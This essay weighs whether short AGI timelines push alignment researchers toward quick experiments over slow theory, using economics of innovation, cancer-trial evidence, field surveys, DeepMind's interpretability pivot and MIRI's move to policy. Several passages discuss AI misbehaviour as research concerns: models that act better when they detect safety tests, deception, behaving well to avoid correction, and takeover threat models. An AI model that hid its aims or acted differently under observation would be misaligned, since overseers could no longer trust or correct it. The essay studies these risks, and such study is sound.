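Wentworth replied that the amount of bad work in alignment bothered him less than its success, because he thought the work that spread best was bad. Gao answered that this had been true of capabilities research too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, the 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on how performance improves with scale. His comparison shows that a field can succeed despite poor incentives and misplaced attention. But people building more capable AI could see whether a larger model performed better, and they could try again whenever they failed. Alignment researchers may not find out in time whether a method works on an AI that can deceive them.

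The exchange also shows that a near deadline can push people away from quick work. Wentworth told Gao that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if people had about ten times as long as they appear to have. Another commenter on his side accepted that piecemeal streetlighting is a decent way for a young science to grow and would eventually solve alignment, and objected only that it would take far too long. If a series of one-year projects needs 50 years to add up to a solution, a short deadline counts against it, as it does against a long theoretical programme.

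Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, defended much of mainstream alignment research against Wentworth, including debate and demonstrations of alarming behaviour, which he thinks influence policy more than long theoretical essays do. He considers mathematical work on alignment neglected and possibly crucial, but he sees many possible futures in which it arrives too late or fails while mainstream ideas succeed. One respondent agreed that mainstream research is valuable but argued that an extra researcher now adds more on the theoretical side, because so few people work there. This is the previous section's argument from logarithmic returns, which doesn't assume that Bob's work is worthless.

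Flinching is the hardest part of Wentworth's account to test. He says that someone who flinches will always find another rationalisation, so a good defence of easy work proves nothing to him. One commenter found it odd that valid arguments against each kind of useless work would fail to persuade anyone. In Wentworth's experience, people readily admit that their approach won't solve alignment, then say it is still a useful part of something larger, which will sometimes be true and sometimes an excuse. Economists who study other sciences don't have to judge motives, because they can observe which projects people chose under different incentives and how well they carried them out.

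### Racing to the easier invention

*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) gives a theory of how competition distorts firms' choice of projects. In this theory, firms race toward easy, less valuable inventions, but they also favour difficult ones when they can keep a larger share of the value. Patents and prizes may fail to correct the problem because a government would need to know about the inventions that firms could have made but didn't. A version of the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution (2017) adds that such policies may leave society worse off than no policy. A prize for the best alignment paper of the year has the same weakness, since the judges compare only the papers that people wrote.

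Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022) later applied the idea to Covid-19 in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*. In their example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug is worth 6, but each loses half its value if the other comes first, because they partly do the same job. Inventing the vaccine first is therefore worth 13 in total (10 + 3), and inventing the drug first is worth 11 (6 + 5). But the drug is easier to invent, and a rival may bring it out while a firm is still working on the vaccine.

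Their formula gives the number of competing firms at which each gains by abandoning the better plan. Suppose one firm would need ten years on average to invent the vaccine and five to invent the drug (both durations are made up), and that people discount future benefits by 5% a year. Society does best if every firm starts with the vaccine, however many firms there are. Two firms will both do so, but with three, each gains by switching to the drug, even though every firm here receives the full social value of whatever it invents.

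We can add a deadline to this model by raising the discount rate, because a constant yearly chance that the work becomes worthless has the same effect in the formula. If the median time to the deadline is five years, starting with the vaccine is still best for society, but now two competing firms are enough to make that plan fail. The deadline reduces the vaccine's advantage, so a smaller reward for being first is enough to outweigh it. If alignment researchers compete for credit in a similar way, a near deadline could push them toward quick work even when the slow project is still better.

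Bryan and colleagues then estimated the size of the distortion from data on hundreds of Covid-19 projects that firms began between January and June 2020. They stopped there because large government subsidies began in late May and would have hidden the effect of competition. They compared the firms' choices with those of a planner who cares only about the total benefit to society. The planner would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines and 17% more on new compounds rather than existing drugs. But most of the vaccine gap disappears if firms are assumed to earn the full value of their inventions. The gap therefore arose mainly because a vaccine is worth far more to society than to its maker, and racing explains only the small remainder.

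For alignment, this makes the race between researchers seem less important than the mismatch between their career incentives and what helps the field, which would exist with any timeline. Bob's career benefits from results he can show, but a solution to ELK would benefit everybody without necessarily doing much more for its finder's career.

The Covid results also assume that twice as many firms invent something twice as fast, which often isn't true of slow research. Under that assumption, a planner with enough firms can finish even the vaccine quickly and has little reason to settle for the drug. Soares's 25-year pieces of sequential work don't speed up like that. If the hard part of alignment is similar, having more people would not justify choosing the harder project, and the planner might sensibly pick the quick one. The pandemic also differed from a deadline because a late vaccine was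 still useful.

In the model, general funding can make the distortion worse because it attracts more competitors, who then race. Bryan and colleagues recommend subsidizing the harder projects, committing in advance to buy the more valuable products, and allowing rivals to do research jointly. An alignment funder could copy the first recommendation by setting aside money for a particular slow problem, but it would need to choose the right problem.

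### Rushing the important work

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021), a theoretical paper, argues that competition leads researchers to put too much into high-return problems and tackle them too soon. This is almost the reverse of streetlighting, since people crowd onto the valuable problems. If the same is true of alignment, haste would make people less careful in their work as well as distort their choice of problems.

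In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found something like this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers deposit their structures in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one on how well it fits the experimental data. These scores make it unusually easy to measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the topic.

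Hill and Stein's main sample has 20,434 structures, each the first published for its protein. They used things known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often scientists would cite each structure. They call this prediction the structure's potential. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

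The high-potential structures were over 60% more likely to be part of a race between teams, though the chance was still only about 10%. Researchers completed them about two and a half months faster, a reduction of 11%, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Adjusting for the size of the protein, a good guide to difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, which suggests that most of the gap isn't due to important proteins being harder to get right.

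The quality gap was also smaller among structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded to map many kinds of protein. They care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of other groups' structures. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, Hill and Stein randomly told researchers that a project faced either more or less competition. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

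The evidence about quality is stronger than the evidence about time. The archive records the time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure, but not the time spent growing the crystals, which can be the longest step. When Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist, the difference in quality remained, but the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

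In an earlier paper on the same archive, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they received less attention. So a fairly modest penalty seems to be enough to make these scientists hurry. Someone who believes that losing a race could end in human extinction has far more reason to hurry, and may cut more corners.

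With a median timeline of five years, finishing a project two and a half months sooner raises its chance of arriving before the deadline by about 3%. That is worth having, but it would not justify a large loss of reliability in a safety method that people will depend on. The gain would be much greater if the deadline were only months away.

The biologists can also repair rushed work. Later teams recover most of the lost quality by depositing new versions of the same structures, usually after a completely new experiment that costs around $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. If an alignment team rushes an important result shortly before the deadline, nobody may have time to redo the work.

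None of this is evidence that researchers avoid important problems. These scientists were drawn to the proteins that others would care about, because everyone could see in advance which proteins those were. Alignment researchers don't agree on which problems matter most. A funder who wanted to attract researchers to a slow problem in the same way would have to make its importance as obvious as a popular protein's, which is hard when capable people doubt that it matters at all.

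### Cancer trials and surrogate endpoints

Cancer research is a closer comparison to the choice between quick and slow projects. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, used the fact that some cancer drugs take much longer to test than others. A trial that has to show patients live longer can finish quickly when the disease is advanced, but takes much longer when it tests an early treatment or prevention. The economists analysed four decades of data (Medical Xpress, 2015) and found that companies do less research where this wait is longer.

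They offer two explanations. Companies may be too impatient. Patents also last for a fixed term, so a long trial uses up years in which the company could have sold the drug without competition. If a company files a 20-year patent before testing begins, a five-year trial leaves 15 years of protected sales, while a 15-year trial leaves five.

The patent term works much like a deadline. Researchers can't change when it ends, and a company that prefers shorter trials may be responding sensibly to the rules. Heidi Williams made this point to Medical Xpress, adding that the public sector is more willing to fund long projects. *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models*, a 2025 study, found that trials run by academic centres and government agencies tend to be longer than those run by drug companies. This is consistent with her claim about the public sector,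 though the correlations are weak and the institutions may be testing different things.

Drug patents differ from the alignment deadline in who loses when time runs out. A patent's expiry hurts the company's profits, but the drug still works, so patients lose when companies avoid long trials. Governments could also lengthen the patent. If the alignment deadline is real, research that finishes after it is worthless to everyone, and a researcher who avoids such work may be serving the public interest as well as her own. In alignment, the distortion comes only from shorter deadlines, such as the end of a one-year grant or a product launch. The cancer evidence is quite relevant to these, and it suggests that people will work to the shorter deadline even when lives depend on slower research.

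Budish and colleagues found that companies return to slow diseases when trials can use a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome doctors care about, such as a change in the blood that predicts survival. Many leukaemia trials can use one. According to Drug Discovery News, leukaemias attracted more trials and more money than other cancers, other things being equal. A trustworthy early measurement is a good remedy if the problem is that nobody can wait for the final outcome.

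A surrogate endpoint helps only if it reliably predicts the real outcome. Williams told SciTechDaily that she and her colleagues favour surrogates only where mainstream medicine has accepted them. In heart disease, doctors could validate them with the Framingham Heart Study, which followed people for decades. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* argues that researchers need many trials with the real outcome before they can trust a surrogate, and that surrogates may therefore save less time than their supporters claim. It also suggests that companies have used surrogates to test drugs earlier in the disease, where the market is larger, and that this loses some of the time saved. Budish and his co-authors might welcome that shift, because companies had neglected early-stage patients.

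Cancer researchers use surrogates far beyond the cases where they are known to work. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers*, from 2022, found that only a third of trials in these diseases used overall survival as their main measure. The share was half for lung cancer and 12% for breast cancer. Critics most often object to progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, which is very often a poor guide to how long patients live. *Cancer medicines*, a 2024 commentary, argues more harshly that whichever surrogate gets a drug to market fastest has tended to dominate, whether or not it is valid.

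These figures also help explain an apparent counterexample to the finding that long trials deter research. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* (2018) notes that companies mainly sponsor trials in cancers of the breast, lung, prostate and bowel. Apart from lung cancer, patients with these cancers often survive for years. Five-year survival at stage III is about 72% for breast cancer and 99% for prostate cancer, compared with 20% for stomach cancer at stage IIIA. But common cancers offer larger markets, and a company that tests a breast cancer drug on tumour growth doesn't have to wait to see how long its patients live. The sponsorship pattern is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that long waits deter research.

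In alignment, the closest equivalent of a surrogate endpoint is a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that researchers use to track progress on a goal for future ones. For example, a team might train a model to hide a fact, then count how often the team's method extracts it. A good proxy task could attract researchers to a hard problem such as ELK, as the blood measurements attracted companies to leukaemia, and it would give Alice something to show her funder. But while doctors can eventually check a surrogate against patients' survival, nobody can yet check a proxy task against the behaviour of an AI more capable than its overseers. By the time anyone can, it may be too late to choose a better proxy.

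## Has alignment research moved toward quick problems, and did timelines move it?

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) tries to show how alignment researchers divided their effort in the year to 30 November 2025. It sorts technical safety work into about 70 agendas, which are groups of projects with similar methods or aims, and estimates the full-time staff on most of them.

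### How the field divides its effort

| Research agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (training models to give better outputs) | more than 500 |
| Safeguards (filters and monitors around a model in use) | 100+ |
| Capability evaluations | 100+ |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their failures) | 100+ |
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 100–200 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
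| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 |
| Heuristic explanations | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |

Some agendas are theoretical, such as heuristic explanations, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda. Arb's staff estimates for eight theoretical agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people. Arb gives no estimate for agent foundations but names eight researchers. On these figures, theory has at most about 80 people, compared with more than 800 in iterative alignment, safeguards, capability evaluations and red-teaming. Both totals are inflated because one person can appear under several agendas, but iterative alignment alone has about six times as many people as theory.

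Iterative alignment is a questionable comparison, though. Arb says the figure of 500 people holds only "in some sense", and it largely covers company teams that turn a raw language model into a usable product. A company that sells a chatbot needs most of these people whatever it believes about when AGI will arrive. Without iterative alignment, the other three quick agendas still have at least 300 people, nearly four times as many as theory.

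Arb classifies work by method, not by how soon it gives results, so the amount of slow research depends on how we count ambitious interpretability. Reverse-engineering one small part of a network may give an answer within weeks. But a complete explanation of a leading model could take many years, and some of the safety benefits would come only at the end. If all ambitious interpretability counts as slow research, the slow total rises to between 114 and about 280 people. That would still be a minority, but critics could no longer say that almost nobody does slow research.

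The theory figures also undercount the people working on the hard problems. Arb estimates that 20 to 40 people work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and much of their work consists of experiments on current models. So researchers have found a quick way to work on ELK, or at least on something that resembles it.

Another way to look for neglect is to count the agendas aimed at each hard problem. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the review's website, does this for a list of classic alignment problems. It links 24 agendas to the problem of specifying human values, but only six to that of building an AI that accepts correction and shutdown. These figures are a poor guide to effort, because an agenda with three people counts as much as one with 500.

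Publication counts show a similar pattern. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists about 770 papers and posts under its agendas, counting some of them more than once. About 8% are under theory and nearly a quarter under evaluations. These counts may overstate slow work, although one would expect them to understate it. The review lists six outputs for safeguards, which more than 100 people work on, and six for the learning-theoretic agenda, which has three people. Arb's reviewers chose which outputs to include, and company staff can spend a year building safeguards without publishing much.

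All these numbers are rough. The reviewers describe themselves as non-specialists in nearly all of the work, spent about two hours on each entry, and used only public information. A commenter from the research company AE Studio found that the review had linked to three of the company's works under nonexistent titles, which Arb has since corrected. The 30–60 figure comes from the website's page *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025). The page's list of names includes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the philosopher David Chalmers, so it is clearly not a staff list.

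Omissions matter more than wrong titles for the question of neglect. Arb admits that it mostly captures work that people can already write a paper about, so it would easily miss a theorist who had spent three years on an unpublished idea. But it would have to have missed about 220 such theorists for theory to match safeguards, capability evaluations and red-teaming. An omission that large is unlikely, because Arb went through every post of the year on the Alignment Forum, where many theorists publish, and asked 50 researchers to check its draft.

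The mix of work researchers choose doesn't reveal their timelines. On the most generous count, theorists make up about a fifth of the people working on theory or the three quick agendas. In the two-project example, if staff are divided in proportion to the value of each kind of work, a median time to the deadline of about 1.4 years would put a fifth of them on slow projects. But so would a median of 2.6 years if the slow project's chance of success were 2% instead of 10%.

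The figures also describe a single year, so they can't show a move toward quick problems. Arb's earlier reviews don't help much. The number of links rose from about 200 in the 2023 edition to about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in 2025, but the reviewers searched harder in 2025 and rearranged the categories. They did give evaluations a top-level section for the first time because there was so much evaluation work. That suggests this work has grown, but not that people left slower projects to do it.

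### DeepMind's interpretability team changes course

Researchers' own explanations are fairly weak evidence about causes, but some are detailed. At the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that over the past year it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team now picks a goal that would help AGI go well, looks for a proxy task on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. When researchers explore without a fixed task, they aim to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and drop it if they see no sign of promise.

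The team's first reason is that models have become more capable, which lets researchers study questions they previously couldn't. For example, some models now recognise when they are taking a safety test and behave better because of it. A team that wants to prevent this in future models can practise on a current model that does it. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), that such experiments had been impossible a year earlier.

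Its second reason is disappointment with earlier progress, both its own and other groups'. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's internal activity down into a small number of recognisable concepts. The researchers judged each version by how few concepts it used and how accurately those concepts reproduced the original activity. After about six months of improving these scores, they had learned little about whether the tools would ever give a full account of a network.

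The researchers learned more when they tried to apply the tools. For instance, they expected a detector built from these concepts to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, but it mostly didn't. The tools were good at suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but simpler methods worked better when the researchers already knew what they were looking for. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

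This case is a poor example of researchers abandoning slow feedback for fast feedback, because the scores for sparse autoencoders were already quick and precise. The team came to think it had been improving the wrong numbers, and switched to another fast measurement that it believes is closer to what matters. Under the definition used here, that could be a move away from streetlighting. But the team also gave up a more ambitious goal, and a critic can object to that without defending the old scores.

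The third reason is that the team wants its work to pay off within about ten years. The team adds that timelines aren't the only consideration, because tighter feedback would still matter if AGI were 20 years away. It thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that people progress faster for the same effort when they can check each one.

The fourth reason does concern timelines. The team is uncertain when AGI will arrive, but thinks it is likely enough in the next two to five years to put extra value on work that would be useful by then. It considers early arrival the most important case to influence, which is close to Cotton-Barratt's argument that people working now have more influence over AI that arrives early. The team says that the value of feedback or the chance of early AGI alone would justify part of its approach, but concedes that someone confident of having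 a very long time would not share some of its urgency.

In the two-project example, disappointment and a deadline can together cause a switch. Suppose some failed experiments lower a researcher's estimate of the slow project's chance of success from 10% to 2%. She should then switch to the quick project if her median timeline is below 9.5 years, up from 2.3 years before the failures. If her median is five years, she switches without having changed her timeline. But she would have stayed with the slow project if her median were 20 years, so the deadline is still part of the explanation. The quick project is better regardless of the deadline only if her estimate falls below 1.2%.

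It is hard to tell which of these cases fits DeepMind. The remark about AGI in 20 years suggests that timelines weren't necessary for the change in method, though people can be wrong about what they would do in situations they haven't faced. In his talk, Nanda gave capable models and the sparse autoencoder work as reasons and didn't mention timelines. He had been more pessimistic in an interview that Wiblin recorded in July 2025. Wiblin's summary of it includes a reason about running out of time, which is that the obstacles to fully understanding AI were too great to overcome before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level or superhuman systems.

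Disappointing results are the best-supported cause, because the team ran tests and cut back a programme in response. Short timelines probably contributed by making a long wait for the ambitious approach less attractive. The revised forecasts described in the first section can't have contributed, since they came in 2026, after the team had changed course. If timelines mattered, the researchers must already have given substantial weight to an early date.

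The team also gives advice that could delay work on hard problems. When the best available proxy tasks are very limited, it usually recommends postponing the research until models are capable enough to allow better ones. This makes sense if such models will arrive well before the deadline. But if the first model that allows a good test is also the first dangerous one, researchers will have started too late.

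The rest of the field had not followed DeepMind by the end of 2025. By Arb's estimates, about two to seven times as many people worked on reverse engineering as on pragmatic interpretability, though the same people can be counted under both. The DeepMind team doesn't want all ambitious work to stop. It regards reverse engineering as one bet among several and says it can't rule out success with more time and investment, but it claims that an additional interpretability researcher will probably do more good with proxy tasks.

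### MIRI turns to policy

Urgency can also move people out of technical research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and added a large engineering-based programme in 2017. By December 2020 its then director, Nate Soares, had concluded that the programme had largely failed. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans.

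MIRI gave two main reasons for the change, which began in 2023. Its staff had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because some of them found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. They had also become more hopeful about politics. Policymakers and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted, and well-known AI scientists had begun to issue similar warnings.

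MIRI continued to do technical work. The statement describes plans to continue alignment research and expand the research team, although MIRI doubted that this work would succeed unless policy gave researchers more time. Later that year, in a comment on a post by Roko, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that some alignment research was continuing, though much less than before. By then MIRI also had a group working on technical questions about governing AI.

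MIRI's timelines weren't short by the definition used here, so its case isn't clear evidence that short timelines drive people out of slow research. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast for AGI was nine years away and the mean was 14.6, with one person expecting it to take 52 years. Under the constant-risk formula, a nine-year median leaves a 54% chance of having at least eight more years, which alone wouldn't rule out a long research project. MIRI's pessimism came from both the time it expected to have and its belief that alignment is extremely difficult and that researchers had made little progress.

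By the time ChatGPT appeared, MIRI's 2017 programme had failed, and MIRI had been looking for a better plan for about two years while supporting its older research on a smaller scale. So at MIRI, as at DeepMind, disappointment with a research programme came before the change, and concern about time was then a reason not to start another long attempt.

An organisation that thinks only slow research will work can sensibly choose policy over quick technical projects. In the two-project example, moving the median deadline from two years to five makes the slow project about five times as valuable, but the quick one only about a quarter more valuable. Someone who cares mostly about slow research therefore has a particularly strong reason to try to delay the deadline, if there is some chance of succeeding. MIRI thought its policy work very unlikely to succeed, but rated every other plan lower.

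Such departures also change the mix of technical work. Suppose that 20 of 100 technical researchers work on slow problems and ten of them leave for policy. The share on slow problems falls from 20% to 11%, although nobody has started a quicker project. Anyone measuring only technical research might wrongly conclude that researchers had switched to quicker, more measurable problems.

Some people thought the change was a mistake. One commenter predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. A dissenting note in the statement argues that research remains MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. Its author wanted MIRI to keep a substantial research programme but shift it toward work that supports regulation, including experiments and safety standards. Standards would be a priority for the next year or two. This would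 have moved MIRI from slow research to quicker research, but the majority didn't choose it.

MIRI says that in 2021 and 2022 it already believed most alignment researchers were working on topics unrelated to the main difficulties or were assuming those difficulties away. This part of the complaint is therefore older than ChatGPT and the forecasts of 2026, so recent forecasts cannot be its original cause. Short timelines in general still could be, because MIRI says it had them even before GPT-4, and other researchers may have had them too.

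### Language models, employers and growth

Some quick research exists because capable models made new experiments possible. In work on emergent misalignment, for example, researchers train a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful advice, and find that it starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. Arb describes this as a new agenda, estimates that 10 to 50 people work on it, and lists 17 outputs. A researcher with a 30-year timeline could find such a result just as interesting as one with a short timeline.

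Early access to the newest models makes quick work even more attractive. At Anthropic, Jack Lindsey's team often begins with a loose question and finds a measurable task only later. One project he supervised began with a month or two of exploring what a chatbot's assistant personality is, before it had a definite goal. DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can work this way partly because the team is among the first to look inside each new model and can read private training records, so it is likely to find something interesting. This advantage comes from working at an AI company and would exist with any timeline.

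Companies also employ people for work with deadlines. Arb profiles five large companies and lists SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, among the legal obligations of all five, and a European code of practice among those of four. A company that must assess a model's risks before release wants tests that give results within weeks and has little use for a theory that will be ready in 2035. Demand for evaluations would therefore grow with the number of new models and the rules that apply to them, even if everyone expected AGI to take decades.

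Timelines may still influence these companies. Arb reports that leaders at three of them have forecast when AI research will be fully automated. The earliest forecast is mid-2027, and the latest is a range from 2028 to 2035. A company that believed these forecasts would have reason to hire for the next model. But it would have that reason even if the forecasts were wrong, because it sells its models and faces regulators. Safety staff make up less than 5% of employees at each of the five companies, so the forecasts have hardly led to a general reassignment of staff to safety.

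The field's growth could have reduced the share of slow research without anyone changing projects. Arb estimates the field is growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, it would be about two and a half times as large after five years. If the number of theorists stayed the same and all the newcomers did experiments, theory's share would fall by 60%. Interpretability has grown even faster, from a handful of people to hundreds in the five years before Wiblin's 2025 interview.

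The newcomers' timelines might explain why they chose experiments, and so might the availability of jobs, supervisors and language models they could use. Newcomers to alignment don't simply avoid distant goals, since interpretability grew while many of its researchers were pursuing the ambitious goal of full reverse engineering. They may be more willing to pursue a distant goal when it comes with experiments they can run soon.

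These alternatives explain a good part of the current mix of research. Company product teams account for most of the largest agenda, the demand for tests explains much of the work on evaluations, and new models explain several newer agendas. The effect of timelines is clearer in decisions about long programmes that were already going badly, such as those of DeepMind's interpretability team and MIRI. Two organisations can't show how common such decisions are, especially since both chose to publish detailed explanations.

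### Money for slow research

Several organisations still fund slow alignment research, so short timelines haven't persuaded everyone to abandon it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project and employs its own theorists. Arb estimates that five to ten people work on an AISI-funded agenda called asymptotic guarantees. They try to prove that a safety procedure would work if it had enough human data, training time and network capacity. Such a proof wouldn't make an actual system safe, but it could show which parts of the procedure need further checks.

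A theoretical programme can also have definite intermediate goals, even if reaching them takes years. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), for example, works on heuristic explanations, an agenda that one to ten people work on. Researchers usually estimate how often a model misbehaves by running it many times and counting the failures, but a failure that occurs once in a billion runs has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million tests. ARC wants to calculate such probabilities from the structure of the network. Its current goal is a method whose predictions are provably at least as accurate as running the model and counting.

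Some other slow programmes fall outside the theory category in Arb's review. Steven Byrnes studies how circuits in the human brain produce social and moral instincts, in the hope of building something similar into AI, and the Astera Institute funds his work. Arb estimates that between 10 and 100 people work on "guaranteed-safe AI", which aims to produce software and control systems with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a safety specification. Its funders include ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. Theorists also have their own conference, ILIAD.

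Quick work has far more funders. Arb writes that money for capability evaluations comes from "basically everyone". Among the year's outputs, it also lists a call for proposals from the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that offered $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research. That total doesn't show how much went to slow projects or how long the grants last, and Arb doesn't add up funding for any agenda. If grants had to be renewed every year, a theorist would be under the same pressure as Alice.

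Lack of money may not be the main obstacle for every slow programme. Arb names four funders for the learning-theoretic agenda (AISI, ARIA, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund) but finds only three people working on it. If the funders' grants could support a larger team, the agenda lacks people able and willing to do the work, as Wentworth would expect. If the grants are small, money may still be what limits the team to three, even with four funders.

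## Can fast feedback reach the problems critics call neglected?

A shortage of theorists would matter much less if quick experiments could solve the problems theorists study. Critics doubt that quick experiments can, mainly because the failures they fear most may never appear in an AI weak enough to test safely.

### What experiments might miss

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Soares reviewed about a dozen plans for making advanced AI safe. He concluded that most would not address the central difficulty even if they met their own goals.

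He calls this difficulty the sharp left turn. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point begin to carry over very quickly to tasks far outside its training, but that its good behaviour won't. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but once people were clever enough, they invented birth control. Much of what modern people can do also comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. If an AI gains abilities by a similar route outside its training, developers can't rely on training to correct its aims as it does so.

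Tools for reading an AI's thoughts could fail at the same moment. Soares imagines scientists who scan animals' brains throughout evolution and learn to decode what the animals see. Their tools work well as far as the primates, but when one species invents language and abstract mathematics, the tools can't decode its reasoning. He expects a system built for ELK to fail the same way, just when people need it.

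Soares thinks researchers have basically no idea how to make a very capable AI reliably turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody would want that AI, but he would consider knowing how to build it an enormous advance. Diamond is far easier to define than honesty, so a plan to make AI safe by training it to be truthful assumes that someone has already solved a harder version of the problem.

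He did not object to experiments as such. He wanted more work on interpretability, though he thought its researchers were aiming too low to cope with a sharp left turn. He also approved of Wentworth's search for concepts that any mind would use to describe the world, because success would solve much of the problem, but he doubted it would succeed. A few theorists whom MIRI supported were working on relevant questions. At their pace over the previous decade, he expected them to need a century, though early breakthroughs or a group of fifty people instead of three to six might shorten that. If the median time to the deadline is five years, the chance of having a century is about one in a million.

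Soares summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". He wrote most of the post as arguments with imaginary versions of other researchers and checked only a few of these with the researchers themselves, so the post is better evidence of his own standard than of their plans.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) gives several reasons for concern that don't require a sudden jump in AI ability. In most technical fields, people build something, see what goes wrong and try again. That doesn't work if nobody sees the problem. For example, a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard will soon see fewer messages, because the developers will let the program fail silently. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's ratings of what it does, similarly removes some faults that the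 raters notice and favours the ones they overlook.

Sometimes nobody knows what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, and its owner never thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Harm can also take decades to appear, as it did with leaded petrol. And some goals are hard to measure. People can use trial and error to find arguments that persuade a voter to support a candidate, but not to learn whether the voter ought to support her. Wentworth takes this last example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

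Wentworth concludes that people should mostly prepare for cases in which trial and error fails, because humanity will probably survive the others anyway. But that conclusion depends on how much people can achieve in each case. As an invented example, suppose the two kinds of case are equally likely, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving if trial and error works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The first kind then adds 10 percentage points to the total risk, and the second adds 45. A team that could remove a twentieth of the smaller risk would reduce the total about twice as much as one that could remove a two-hundredth of the larger.

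Wentworth's later position is similar. In *The Plan* (2025), he argues that engineers succeed by trial and error mostly where a solid theory already narrows the search. He plans to stay on foundational questions until very late, even if timelines are short. He gets feedback by checking his mathematics against ordinary physical systems. For instance, once the molecules in a box of gas have collided for a short time, their number, their total energy and the volume of the box contain all the information that any kind of mind could use to predict how they will move. Checks like this can show fairly quickly whether a theory of concepts fits gases, but not whether it will help anyone control an AI.

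### The argument from untestable failures

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, gave a simpler version of the argument with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduces a passage from the book's supplementary material. It separates the time before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone from the time after. Developers have to align the AI in the first period, and the alignment then has to hold in the second, under conditions in which they could never thoroughly test it. The argument has three premises:

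1. An AI that people can no longer correct will be more capable than any AI they have tested, and will have opportunities that no tested AI had.
2. Some failures appear only in those conditions, either because new abilities change what the AI does or because it had been behaving well to avoid correction.
3. People get no second attempt after such a failure.

If all three premises are true, no earlier test can show such a failure happening, and the method people rely on has to work the first time. Earlier tests could still be informative, though. Engineers can't try out a Mars lander on Mars before sending it, but they can test its parachute in a wind tunnel, and they know how Martian air differs from the air in the tunnel. Critics who dismiss fast feedback need a fourth premise, that experiments on weaker AI reveal little about what a much stronger AI will do. Most of the disagreement is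 about this premise, because nobody has a theory that connects today's models with later ones the way physics connects the wind tunnel with Mars.

Some replies to the book are mainly about its confidence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's claim that it is more than 98% likely. Lawfare lists the difficulty of alignment among three questions the book leaves open. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. The three have a stake in the matter, since they work on AI and were answering people who call that work dangerous.

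Their complaint does show a drawback of the second premise, though. In his 2022 post, Soares wrote that, on his view, people shouldn't expect much more advance evidence than they already had. If so, well-behaved models are only weak evidence against it. The view may still be true, but people would have to judge it almost entirely by its reasoning.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) agrees with Wentworth that trial and error probably won't produce an AI that fully accepts human correction, but denies that anyone can know this in advance. Its rough estimate of the chance of success generously assumes that the AI is about as capable as a team of a thousand brilliant people, thinks in readable text, already accepts correction most of the time, and has extremely cautious operators. It gives a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the attempt, 50% that deception does, and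 70% that confusion about the goal does. If these dangers are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

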